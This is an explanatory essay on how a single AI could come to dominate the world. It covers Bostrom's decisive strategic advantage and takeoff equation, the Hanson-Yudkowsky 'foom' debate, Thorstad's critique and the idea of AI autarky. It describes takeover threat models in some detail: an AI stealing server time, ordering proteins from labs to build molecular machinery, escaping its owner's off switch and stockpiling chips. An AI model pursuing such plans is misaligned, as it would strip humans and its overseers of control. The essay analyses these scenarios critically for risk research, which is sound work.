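# How One AI Could Come to Dominate a World of Humans and Machines: The Growth Stories and Their Problems

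## What dominance by one AI means, and how fast it would have to grow

For about two decades, researchers who study advanced AI have argued over whether a single AI system could come to control the whole world, including its people and other machines. Part of the argument is about whether an AI would want such control. Another part is about whether it could grow enough to gain it. Any AI starts out small compared with the world, and it is far from obvious that any workable series of steps would make it dominant.

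Hadshar (2025) pointed out in *AI might let a few people control everything* that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. Any new AI would start among billions of people, the firms and states they run, and other AI systems that rivals have built with similar methods. All of these keep improving too, as firms buy better tools and copy one another and competing laboratories train new models. An AI that gets better every month may therefore improve no faster than they do.

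### One AI, and what it would hold

Because software is easy to copy, "one AI" needs a definition. Here, a *single AI* means one system, or many copies of one system, acting on one set of aims. The shared aims matter most. In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Katja Grace (2014) noted that all the running copies of an AI could together be far more capable than humanity and still hold no strategic advantage if different parties controlled different copies. For example, a company might sell versions of its model to thousands of customers and adjust each version to the customer's goals. The model would have taken over the world in a loose sense, but its copies would be working for much of society, often against each other.

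Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, distinguished four situations in which AIs could disempower all humans if they tried. In the "unilateral" one, a single AI agent could do it without the cooperation of any other AI. In another, a set of AIs could do it by coordinating. In the other two, many AIs seek power separately, within a short period or over a long one, and their combined efforts disempower humans even though the AIs may be fighting each other. Only the unilateral case is clearly dominance by one AI. A coordinated set comes close if its members share the same aims, as copies of one model might. Carlsmith thought the unilateral case was easier to prevent than the coordinated one, by keeping the rest of the world strong relative to each AI, but suspected that the rest of the world would need other powerful AIs to stay strong. Those other AIs might then be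 able to coordinate.

Bostrom supplied the two standard terms for what the winner would hold. One is a *decisive strategic advantage*, which an actor has when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (Bostrom 2014, quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). An actor that is the richest or has the best technology still lacks this advantage if everyone else could resist it together.

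The older term, *singleton*, comes from set theory, where it means a set with one member. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used it for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine (one far beyond human ability). A singleton can contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, and if it is a machine, its inhabitants might hardly notice it from day to day. A government of all the Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

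A singleton can also form without anyone winning a contest for control. Bostrom allowed that one could form because all advanced cultures converge on the same values, or because a self-enforcing moral code spreads until adopting it is in everyone's interest. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton of some kind, citing the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. That trend is weak evidence about AI, because most of its steps joined many groups into larger ones, and a world that reached a single government that way would have done so without one machine taking control.

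Both terms describe a position but don't specify how an agent would reach it. A *growth story* is a step-by-step account of how an agent goes from having a small share of the world's power to controlling it.

### Being able to take over, and doing it

An agent might get a decisive strategic advantage and never use it, so Grace split Bostrom's question in two, asking whether any project will get the advantage and whether that project will use it to form a singleton.

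The usual historical example is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. *Superintelligent takeover*, Ben Walker's Dialogue Review article based on the same chapter of Bostrom's book, describes two ways the United States could have made its supremacy permanent. One was to build up its arsenal and threaten or carry out a first strike on the Soviet Union, which Bertrand Russell at times supported and John von Neumann advocated. The other was to create a world government with a nuclear monopoly. The United States tried a mild version of this in 1946 with the Baruch plan, which would have put nuclear technology under a United Nations agency and removed the great powers' veto on nuclear matters. Stalin saw that the American-aligned side could outvote the Soviet Union, and the plan collapsed.

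According to Dialogue Review, Bostrom argues that an AI would have fewer reasons than humans to hold back. States rarely stake everything on an even chance of doubling what they have, but an AI might. An AI that is one coherent agent would also be free of the internal splits that human movements fear. Finally, a nuclear strike on Soviet cities would have been enormously damaging in human, moral and financial terms, whereas an AI might be able to disarm its rivals without killing anyone.

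The point about splits assumes that the AI is a single AI in the strict sense, with all its copies keeping the same aims, which a growth story has to establish. The nuclear example is also weaker than it looks. In the discussion under Grace's guide, a reader objected that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing a great deal of territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities might not have crippled it. If so, the United States had a large but not decisive advantage in 1945, and its restraint is weaker evidence of how someone with a decisive advantage would behave. Grace added that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that no small group inside the bomb project could easily have used the bomb to gain dominance for itself.

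### An AI and its owner

Grace's remark about small groups bears on a common confusion in writing on AI races, between an AI that dominates the world and a company or state that uses an AI it controls to dominate the world. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes President Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and replies that at most one party could win, with no guarantee that it would be the United States. It then describes the less familiar danger that humanity could lose control over AI altogether in an arms race, in which case the party that "wins" the race would gain nothing.

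*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes the same split in expert opinion. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Adherents of the extinction doctrine mostly agree with them about the pace and extent of AI progress, but expect its makers to lose control of the superintelligence. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over many human tasks without giving any one actor the means to prevail over all the rest.

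The owner of an AI could use it to dominate others even if it always obeyed. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a very small group, or even one person, could seize a state by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, so that they would no longer need to win human supporters. In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours treats a few people choosing the goals of widely deployed AI as a separate problem from takeover by an AI that seeks power for itself.

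Dominance by an AI and dominance by its owner involve mostly the same growth. If a company's AI outgrows the world, the company dominates if the AI obeys it, and the AI dominates if it has its own aims and can get free of the company. Getting free is an extra step, and a hard one, because the owner starts with control of the data centres, the bank accounts and the off switch. But the owner's success can also give an AI most of the growth it needs to dominate, and a growth story about a company or a country may become one about an AI quite late on.

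### The arithmetic of shares

Suppose everyone's size (wealth, output, computing power or some other measure) grows exponentially, so that it doubles in a fixed time. If everyone has the same doubling time, shares never change. Forethought gives the example of the American economy, which is about eight times the size of the British one. If both grow at the same rate, the ratio will still be eight to one a century later.

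An agent gains ground only by the difference between its growth and the world's. Let the agent double every *a* years and the rest of the world every *w* years. The agent then doubles relative to the rest of the world every *D* years, where

1/*D* = 1/*a* − 1/*w*.

Each such step is a *relative doubling*. Forethought estimates that countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years in recent history. If the rest of the world grows at that pace, an agent that doubles every year makes a relative doubling about every 12.4 months. If the rest of the world speeds up to doubling every two years, the same agent needs two years for each relative doubling. If the rest of the world also doubles every year, the agent's relative size never changes.

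An AI that starts at one millionth of the size of the rest of the world needs about 20 relative doublings to reach parity, since 20 doublings multiply a quantity by 1,048,576. To reach parity in ten weeks, it must make one relative doubling every three and a half days. At its recent pace, the world economy would grow by less than half of one percent in that time, so nearly all of the change would have to come from the AI's own growth. If the same advances in AI helped everyone else to double every week, the AI would need 30 doublings of its own in the ten weeks, or one every two and a third days.

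The starting point changes the task a great deal:

| Starting share of the world | Relative doublings to parity with the rest | Pace needed for ten weeks | Pace needed for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 19.9 | one per 3.5 days | one per 6 months |
| One ten-thousandth | 13.3 | one per 5.3 days | one per 9 months |
| 1% (more than any company earns) | 6.6 | one per 10.6 days | one per 18 months |
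| 25% (about the largest country) | 1.6 | one per 44 days | one per 6.3 years |

The ten-year column looks much less outlandish than the ten-week one. Successful young companies have doubled every six months for a while. Sustaining that pace for 20 doublings in a row is harder, because the agent runs through its easy customers and cheap inputs and other people start to copy it.

An AI growing at a steady exponential rate also stays small for most of its rise. In the ten-week example, it is still only about a thousandth of the size of the rest of the world at the end of week five, and it reaches one eighth ten and a half days before parity. After parity, it needs about 23 more days to hold 99% of the total. Anyone watching only its share would see little for most of the period, though its growth rate would be conspicuous from the start to anyone able to measure it.

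The AI researcher Paul Christiano put the same problem in terms of productivity in a guest section of Grace's guide. Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a technical edge does research more slowly than the rest of the world unless its edge outweighs the difference in size. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Christiano called a gain that large conceivable but unlikely, and later noted that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, while a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

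A reader, diegocaleiro, objected that this is too strict a requirement. An agent might need to match only some crucial part of the world, such as its armies, or might steal what others produce. The objection seems right about Bostrom's definition, which doesn't require parity in output, though parity is a convenient marker. Christiano replied that AI looks better suited to production than to war, and that a dominant firm is more likely to have its assets seized than to rob the world and get away with it.

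Christiano did concede that a company could get around this arithmetic, because the importance of different resources can change abruptly. If AI research capacity suddenly came to matter more than anything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might hold 90%. That is equivalent to more than 16 relative doublings, even though the company would not have grown at all. This works only if the change is fast and unexpected, since otherwise other people would buy up the resource beforehand.

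### Four questions for any growth story

The arithmetic shows only how much an agent must gain on the world. Anyone who proposes a growth story must also explain how the agent would do so, by answering four questions.

The number of relative doublings an AI needs to become dominant depends on where it starts. A lone program on rented servers needs many more than a model that already runs half the world's offices. The starting point also depends on what is measured, since an AI may have little income but a lot of research ability.

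Anyone who argues that one AI could come to dominate needs to show what compounds faster for it than for everyone else, since compounding alone is common. Grace asked readers why an abrupt explosion should seem plausible for intelligence when people expect only steady exponential returns from invested money, which also produces more of itself. One reader answered that improving one's own mind is an entirely new field of investment, and that modern growth would itself look explosive to a premodern society. But a new field is usually open to more than one investor. The economist Robin Hanson has long made this point against the idea that one small project could outgrow the whole world. His objection needs an answer even if growth speeds up with size, which would let the leader pull away from followers on the same curve.

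An AI runs on chips, electricity and buildings that people make and maintain, and it may also need customers or human allies. Carlsmith observed that no human today could take over the world without other humans' cooperation. Anyone who can withhold something essential can limit how far the AI grows until it finds a substitute.

Rivals could stop one AI from becoming dominant by copying its methods, governments by confiscating its assets, and its owners by switching it off. Its growth could also run into a shortage that even a very clever AI couldn't fix quickly. Some of these obstacles weaken as the AI gets ahead. Bostrom, for example, expected an agency with a decisive technological lead to use it to keep others from catching up. The obstacles therefore have to take effect while the AI is still small enough for the rest of the world to defeat it.

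## A small project whose AI overtakes the world in weeks

In the oldest growth story, a project with a tiny share of the world's resources builds an AI that is good at designing AIs. The AI designs a better version of itself, that version designs a better one still, and within weeks the project is more powerful than everyone else put together. Hanson calls this a *local explosion* because the growth happens inside one project while the rest of the economy carries on much as before. Many people who argue about it call it "foom".

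### From Good to Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, set out the basic idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so it could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He put the odds at better than even that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, which no one did. He also guessed that it would use "vast artificial neural circuitry", much as today's leading AI systems use large artificial neural networks.

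This argument leaves the speed of the explosion open. Each new design might take a day or a decade, and it might be twice as good as the last one or 1% better. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to say what the speed would depend on, using the first nuclear reactor as an illustration. In the pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late. If the neutrons that come out at once had reached 1.0006 by themselves, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

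How fast an AI improves depends on how much further improvement each round makes possible and how long each round takes. An AI that had to wait for a new chip factory in every round would grow slowly even if each round brought large gains, but one that could rewrite its own code might get through many rounds in a day.

Yudkowsky described three outcomes. In a "fizzle", returns shrink so fast that even a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann isn't worth the cost of building. In a "combustion", AIs gradually speed up the whole world economy and no single one matters much, which is roughly the view he attributed to Hanson. In an "explosion", the first AI to get good returns from short rounds of self-improvement leaves everyone behind. It starts by rewriting its software and by buying or stealing time on other people's servers. By the time those gains run out, it is clever enough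 to work out how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours. It uses the proteins to build molecular machinery, which then builds faster processors. In this version, the AI needs only some computers and a mail-order service from other people, and only briefly.

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, told the story more systematically and with less detail about the ending. He defined a takeoff as an AI's climb from the level of one human adult with today's tools to far beyond the combined intellectual ability of humanity. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. He was less sure how large the project would be. It might have to be a very large research programme, but he did not rule out a lone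 hacker, particularly if the AI turned out to need only a few basic principles and other people had already published most of the groundwork.

### The equation

Bostrom put the argument into one equation:

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

Here *I* is the system's intelligence. *O* is *optimization power*, the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. *R* is *recalcitrance*, the effort each further unit of intelligence takes. Bostrom had no unit for intelligence and called the expression "merely qualitative", but it is still useful for seeing which assumptions the argument depends on.

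Optimization power comes from the system itself, the project's staff, and the rest of the world, whose published research and cheaper chips the project can use. At first the system contributes almost nothing. Bostrom's *crossover* is the point at which it starts to contribute more than the staff and the outside world combined. From then on, each gain in the system's intelligence adds substantially to the optimization power behind the next gain.

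Suppose that recalcitrance stays at a constant level *k*, and that the system does all the work on itself, so that *O* = *I*. Then

d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*, and so *I* = *A* exp(*t*/*k*),

where *A* is the starting level. This is ordinary exponential growth, with a doubling time of about 0.69*k*. Bostrom thought the doubling time might be mere seconds if the gains came from software, and longer if the AI had to build hardware. The equation can't settle which, because *k* is an input.

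Now suppose that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Bostrom took this case from the history of computing. If a constant outside effort *c* doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, each unit of improvement must be getting easier in proportion to the capacity already there. That means *R* = 1/*I*, and d*I*/d*t* = *cI*. Growth is still only exponential, because the outside effort is constant. But once the system adds its own effort to that of the outsiders, the equation becomes

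d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*.

At the crossover the two efforts are equal, so *I* = *c*, and the solution from there is

*I* = *c* exp(*ct*) / (2 − exp(*ct*)).

The denominator reaches zero when exp(*ct*) = 2, so the formula gives infinite intelligence exactly one old doubling time, or eighteen months, after the crossover.

| Intelligence relative to the crossover | Months since the crossover | Months taken by the latest doubling |
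|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 times | 12.2 | 4.7 |
| 8 times | 14.9 | 2.7 |
| 16 times | 16.4 | 1.5 |
| 32 times | 17.2 | 0.8 |

The system passes a thousand times its crossover level about a day before the 18 months are up, and the next doubling takes less than ten hours. Bostrom expected physical limits to break the assumption about recalcitrance before growth became infinite, and he offered both cases only as illustrations. Even this very generous case gives only a fourfold gain in the first year, with nearly all the growth coming in the last few weeks.

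Bostrom did not work through a case in which recalcitrance rises. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, the ratio of *O* to *R* stays constant. The system then gains the same amount of intelligence every month, so its percentage growth slows. The same feedback loop can therefore produce explosive or steady growth, depending on how recalcitrance changes.

He had several reasons to expect low recalcitrance near the human level. An AI might lack a single insight and improve sharply once someone found it. More hardware might be easy to buy, since a program that runs on a personal computer could get thousands of times more computing power for about a million dollars. An AI that read as well as a ten-year-old, but vastly faster, could master the Library of Congress in a few weeks.

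In *Superintelligence 6*, the part of her reading guide on this chapter, Grace said she was not persuaded. A commenter on the guide asked why an AI would reach human level without already having read most of the internet while learning to read. Similarly, a project that could gain a lot from cheap computers would probably have bought them earlier. This objection has held up well. Language models learned to read by reading a large part of the internet, long before they could do a skilled adult's work, so they had already made most of that one-off gain when they reached that level.

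Explosive growth would also explain how one project could leave close rivals behind. In Bostrom's example, a project needs nine months to get from the human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and its nearest rival is six months behind. The leader finishes three months before the rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom also compared six military and space technologies, including the atomic bomb and satellite launches, and found gaps between the United States and the Soviet Union of roughly one month to five years. If a takeoff lasts only weeks, an ordinary lead could be enough to leave rivals behind.

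### Hanson's objection

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated this with Yudkowsky in blog posts in late 2008, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool that is looking for investors. It has found a set of tools that help improve one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

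The nearest real case Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and he led a team that tried to do it. In 1968 the team showed an audience in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It was years ahead of everyone else in what Hanson considered the most powerful invention of the century. But its tools don't seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson thought that good tools need thousands of small insights on top of a few big ones, and that the small ones usually build up in a large community of people who make and use the tools.

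When Bostrom's book came out in 2014, Hanson restated the objection in terms of growth rates. A project can't outgrow the world unless it innovates faster than the world does. Bostrom's diagram of a takeoff keeps everyone else's ability fixed at its 2014 level while the project's AI climbs past it. But millions of people outside the project are also trying to write better software, and some are looking for better ways to write it. If better software makes it easier to write better software, it helps them too, so the feedback loop in Bostrom's equation may be real without giving one small project an advantage over the rest.

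Hanson also doubted that one project could suddenly make large gains in intelligence. He thinks "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, which a mind does by combining many separate skills. A system that innovates well in all areas probably needs thousands of good components, and one that innovates far better than the world needs better versions of most of them. He compared expecting one project to invent superintelligence to hearing in the year 1000 that industry was coming and imagining that a single blacksmith would create it. Industry required thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

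The project also has a problem with secrecy. If it sells its improvements, it earns money to grow on, but its customers and competitors improve as well. If it keeps them to itself, nobody can copy them, but it gives up the revenue and has to fund an enormous research effort from a small budget. (Hanson doubted more generally that any part of a modern economy could cut itself off from the rest and still thrive.)

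Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reprinted a later version, in which Hanson allowed that the AI might steal resources as well as innovate. Hanson thought this wouldn't help the AI much, because it would have to be better at stealing than the rest of the world, aided by its own AIs, was at preventing theft. He then listed fifteen reasons for doubt. For example, in 60 years of research, the high-level design of AI systems had made only a modest difference to their performance, progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware, and humans had beaten other primates mainly by sharing culture. He said the scenario looked like a comic-book supervillain plot. Muehlhauser counted Hanson among the best-informed critics of the idea, but agreed with a reader's complaint that the works Hanson cited were much less conclusive than his assertions.

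### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's team had built better tools but had not gained better brains from them. Likewise, the inventors of farming, science and computers could use the gains for almost anything except making their own brains larger or faster. Yudkowsky argued that an AI could use its gains to improve its own brain in these ways, so its growth should be much steeper than any in human history. If so, economic history is a poor guide to what a self-improving AI would do.

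He also replied to the point that everyone shares in progress. China was growing much faster than Australia at the time because it could import existing knowledge, which fits Hanson's picture. But the ancestors of humans kept pulling further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never spread to chimpanzees. AI could resemble either case, depending on how easily one AI can use another's improvements. AIs should all improve together if they are similar and their makers trade freely, but a leader could pull ahead if designs differ so much that code from one AI is useless to another and the leading projects keep their secrets.

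Yudkowsky expected the first outcome, mainly because he expected very large returns. He showed why their size matters with a deliberately absurd case, in which a simple trick gives its discoverer superintelligence and molecular manufacturing within five seconds. Nobody else would find the trick in that time, and the discoverer wouldn't sell it, because keeping it secret would be worth more than any buyer could offer. This also answers Hanson's point about revenue, at least for a project that needs only a few days of secrecy, but a project that needs years would still have to cover its expenses.

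All of this depends on the returns being huge, and Yudkowsky didn't claim to have shown that. In much of his report, he calls for someone to model the question properly. He also moved some way towards Hanson's view. Open-source chess programs had improved faster once their makers shared algorithms, and he said this had made him take a world of many trading AIs significantly more seriously.

The argument resumed in October 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. The program learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and after three days it was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side, because a single company with a fairly simple design had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and produced a better player within days. Hanson replied that computer science had long had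 simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that a handful of these tools had never produced broad intelligence.

Hanson's reply was fair but incomplete. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can easily play millions of games against itself, which isn't true of running a company or designing a drug. But AlphaGo Zero showed that one learning method can produce a skill that looks like thousands of accumulated tricks. It gave less support to the idea of a lasting lead, because DeepMind published the method, and within about a year volunteers and researchers at Facebook had used it to build strong programs of their own.

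### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Hanson accepts that AI could make the whole economy grow extremely fast, but doubts that one small part of it could pull far ahead of the rest. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the fast growth itself. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he points out that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold, far too slow for a takeover in weeks. Bostrom and others therefore turn to growth curves that reach infinity in a finite time. Such curves have a poor record. A well-known model from 1960 fitted one to the history of world population and projected an infinite population in 2026, compared with an actual figure of a little over 8 billion.

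Thorstad expects a slowdown mainly because good ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, and an AI doing the research would face the same problem. An inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research yielded more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Chips kept improving on schedule from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry added enough money and people to make up for an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity.

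Bottlenecks are a separate problem. If a tenth of the work in a process can't be sped up, the whole process can never run more than ten times faster, however fast the rest becomes. Making better hardware requires mining, building factories and generating power, and nobody can make all of those a thousand times faster overnight. Hardware also has physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the heat that a circuit can stand.

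His last reason is that more computing power adds less intelligence than people assume. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. Transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold in 50 years, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

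Thorstad then applies this to Bostrom's second case, which assumes that the capacity of AI systems doubled every 18 months under constant effort. But the effort wasn't constant, and doubling hardware isn't the same as doubling intelligence. He argues that once both errors are corrected, recalcitrance has been rising, and Bostrom's own equation no longer gives even exponential growth.

The chip figures can also support the opposite conclusion. Chips went through about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so an eighteen-fold rise in the effort per doubling means each one took, on average, roughly 14% more effort than the last. Human research effort grows only as fast as firms can hire. If the chips did the research, each doubling could provide up to twice as much effort for the next, far more than the extra 14% needed, and the doublings would come faster and faster. Recalcitrance in Bostrom's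 sense, the effort per unit of capacity, fell enormously over the period, even though the effort per doubling rose.

This reply assumes that doubling the number of chips doubles the amount of useful research. Bostrom had a reason to expect something like that, since twice as many computers can run twice as many copies of an AI, even if no single copy gets cleverer. But copies may duplicate one another's work or wait for the same experiments. A feedback loop that depends on making new chips would also take years, because it needs new factories.

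Thorstad's evidence of linear gains is also weaker than it looks, because it depends on the scale. In the Elo system for rating chess and Go players, every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. One candidate is the length of the tasks AI systems can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. In 2025 the evaluation group METR estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years. This answers Thorstad's challenge, but it doesn't show that returns are holding up, because spending on AI also rose exponentially over those years.

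Thorstad seems right that Bostrom never showed recalcitrance would stay low for long enough. He makes a weaker case that a large burst of growth is improbable. He concedes that diminishing returns may not stop "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what people now know, and neither he nor Bostrom says how big a jump would be enough for world domination. His strongest argument against this particular story is the one about bottlenecks, because almost nothing can be built in weeks.

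### Hanson's 2023 restatement and a critic's answer

Hanson (2023) revisited his position in *AI risk, again*, after ChatGPT set off a new wave of worry. He wrote that if past trends continue, some time in the next few centuries the world economy will go through a transition of about a decade, probably because of AI, and afterwards double every few months or faster. But he rejected the idea that one small venture would bring this about alone. For that to happen, the venture would have to stumble on a single extremely potent innovation and keep all other ventures from using it. The resulting system would have to manage its enormous size and pursue its own plans, while its owners either failed to detect the danger in their tests or tested too late.

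Hanson allowed that all of this was logically possible, but thought it far outside experience. Even the rise of humans, farming and industry, which he called the three biggest innovations in history, carried large parts of the world along together. A few days later, he added a note answering people who said that models that predict the next word would match or beat humans if they had enough data and hardware. He wrote that even this would not be enough for a rapid explosion. To attempt one, such a model would have to be very good at designing and testing new AI systems, and it still might not succeed.

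*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply from a blogger in Yudkowsky's camp, objected first to the use of trends. The blogger argued that people would judge whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York could wipe out humanity by looking at what such a bomb does, rather than at the speed of past economic transitions. The blogger then answered Hanson's conditions in turn. A superintelligent AI wouldn't have to worry about competitors using its innovation, because it could build a highly productive economy of its own from scratch. Its powers would far exceed the difficulty of coordinating itself. The lack of a precedent proved little, since an intelligence explosion would be a unique event.

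The objection about trends has some force, because Hanson's trend rests on very few transitions. The other answers are circular. One commenter on the post noted that an AI becomes that intelligent only after it has exploded, so its intelligence can't explain why nobody noticed or stopped its early growth. Another reader replied that carelessness would be enough, since AI developers in 2023 couldn't reliably measure dangerous abilities or automatically halt a training run that produced them. Carelessness might explain why the owners fail to act, but not how a small AI would outpace all the other AIs, which was Hanson's main question.

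### How the story looks now

Progress in AI has contradicted Hanson's view of the nature of intelligence. He expected AI to improve skill by skill, as many separate teams built and traded better components. Instead, one general method improved translation, programming, mathematics and much else at the same time. It trains a large neural network to predict text and then rewards it for good answers. The overall design mattered far more than he had thought. His 2023 remark that chatbots were quite unlike self-improving agents is also badly out of date, because the leading models now work as agents and help to build their successors.

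His view of where the thousands of small insights come from has proved more accurate. They came from a very large community, through the text and code that millions of people had written and every developer could collect. The resulting AIs are also much more alike than Yudkowsky expected. Rival companies use similar networks and data, so an idea that works for one usually works for the others.

Events have counted more heavily against the idea that the project would be small. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and the data centres that companies have built since then cost billions. Bostrom had allowed that the first human-level machine might come from a large project with "pricey supercomputers, which cannot be cheaply scaled", which would make a slower takeoff more likely. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall came closer still in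 a comment under Muehlhauser's post, predicting that AI would start to work, that money and talent would pour in, and that the results would attract more of both. That feedback loop has been much easier to see than an AI rewriting itself in a basement, and it involves investors, chip makers and customers who can all watch it happen.

Even protein folding, a step in the AI's secret plan in Yudkowsky's story, turned out differently. DeepMind largely solved the prediction problem in 2020 with a specialised program and released the code in 2021, the same year a university team published a rival program.

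None of this rules out a local explosion later. Yudkowsky himself thought any particular advance had well under a 50% chance of setting one off, but that it was much more likely that one of them would do so over some decades. A small group could still discover a method that needs far less computing power than today's, and it would find many more AI chips to rent or steal than in 2014. But the large developers are looking for the same kind of method, with more researchers and more chips to test it on. The small group would have to find it first, keep it secret, and get a very large gain from it before any of them caught up.

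## An AI that can do without the human economy

An AI on rented servers can grow only as fast as other people supply chips and electricity, and large deliveries of either take years. In another version of the takeover story, the AI avoids this limit by acquiring factories that can build computers, power plants and more factories, so it no longer depends on suppliers who could slow it down or cut it off. Economists call this self-sufficiency *autarky*.

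### From molecular factories to independence

Yudkowsky set out the idea in "Total Nano Domination", a November 2008 post in his debate with Hanson. He noted that people had used computers to make better computers for decades, yet no company or country had compounded a lead in computing until it took over the world. He thought one reason was that a computing group carries out only a few of the steps it depends on. A team like Engelbart's could improve its software, but it still had to buy chips from a company like Intel and power from the electric company. As long as it kept its discoveries to itself, it couldn't use them to make the chips better or the power cheaper.

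With molecular manufacturing, an AI could do most of those steps itself. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in the 1980s, imagining machines that build objects by putting atoms or molecules exactly where they should go. Yudkowsky wrote that, for such a machine, the environment contains "an unlimited supply of perfectly machined spare parts". If the machine can also make solar cells for energy and copy itself, its owner needs little from anyone else and can use every improvement immediately in the next round of production.

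Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with time travel. He guessed that if someone sent a modern computer back to 1950, even the Soviet Union couldn't use it to take over the world, because nobody would have the chip factories to make more. A molecular factory sent back with designs for fusion generators and surveillance bacteria might be enough, because it "swallows its own supply chain" and so wouldn't depend on other factories.

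He had doubts about the story himself. Someone could have self-copying machines without being able to govern with them, and the weapons would still have to be designed and debugged. Self-copying also comes in degrees. A factory might make 50%, 90% or 99% of its own parts and still need one expensive computer chip from outside. If 25 countries were racing, the first to have machines that could copy themselves from raw dirt would face rivals whose machines could do so from prepared materials, and the old nuclear missiles would all still be there.

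Relying on imports for even one component can greatly limit an AI's growth. Suppose an AI can make everything in a new robot except the chips, which account for 1% of the cost. Each dollar it spends on imports then yields a hundred dollars' worth of robot. But if its supplier expands chip deliveries by 20% a year, its robot population will eventually grow by 20% a year too, however fast it makes everything else. A stockpile would delay this limit. With 1,000 robots and enough chips for another million, the AI could double its robot population about ten times before the supply of new chips limited it again. That is half the doublings an AI needs to go from one millionth of the world's size to parity if the rest of the world doesn't grow, so stockpiling could matter almost as much as self-sufficiency.

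Yudkowsky also worried about how quickly small leads would grow once anyone could rebuild everything on the spot. He imagined emulated human researchers running at 10,000 times normal speed, which would give a team with a 50-minute lead almost a year of extra thinking time. Hanson asked whether this assumed that one site could make everything about as cheaply as the whole world economy, and double its output in much less than a day. Yudkowsky answered that his scenario depended little on bulk production, because a cubic metre of molecular computers and roughly a megawatt of power could run enough emulated researchers to outnumber a large group of living ones.

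Nobody has built a factory of this kind. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found a few small non-profits working on it and little explicit attention from universities, though related fields such as DNA nanotechnology were active. An AI would therefore have to invent most of the technology while still buying its laboratory equipment from people.

### The cost of going it alone

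Hanson replied the same day with extracts from his essay *Dreams of Autarky* (1999, revised 2001). In it he accused futurists, himself included, of a bias towards picturing future technology as a set of small independent units, much like the tribes in which humans evolved. But the modern world got rich by having each place specialise and buy nearly everything else from far away. When regions had little contact with one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

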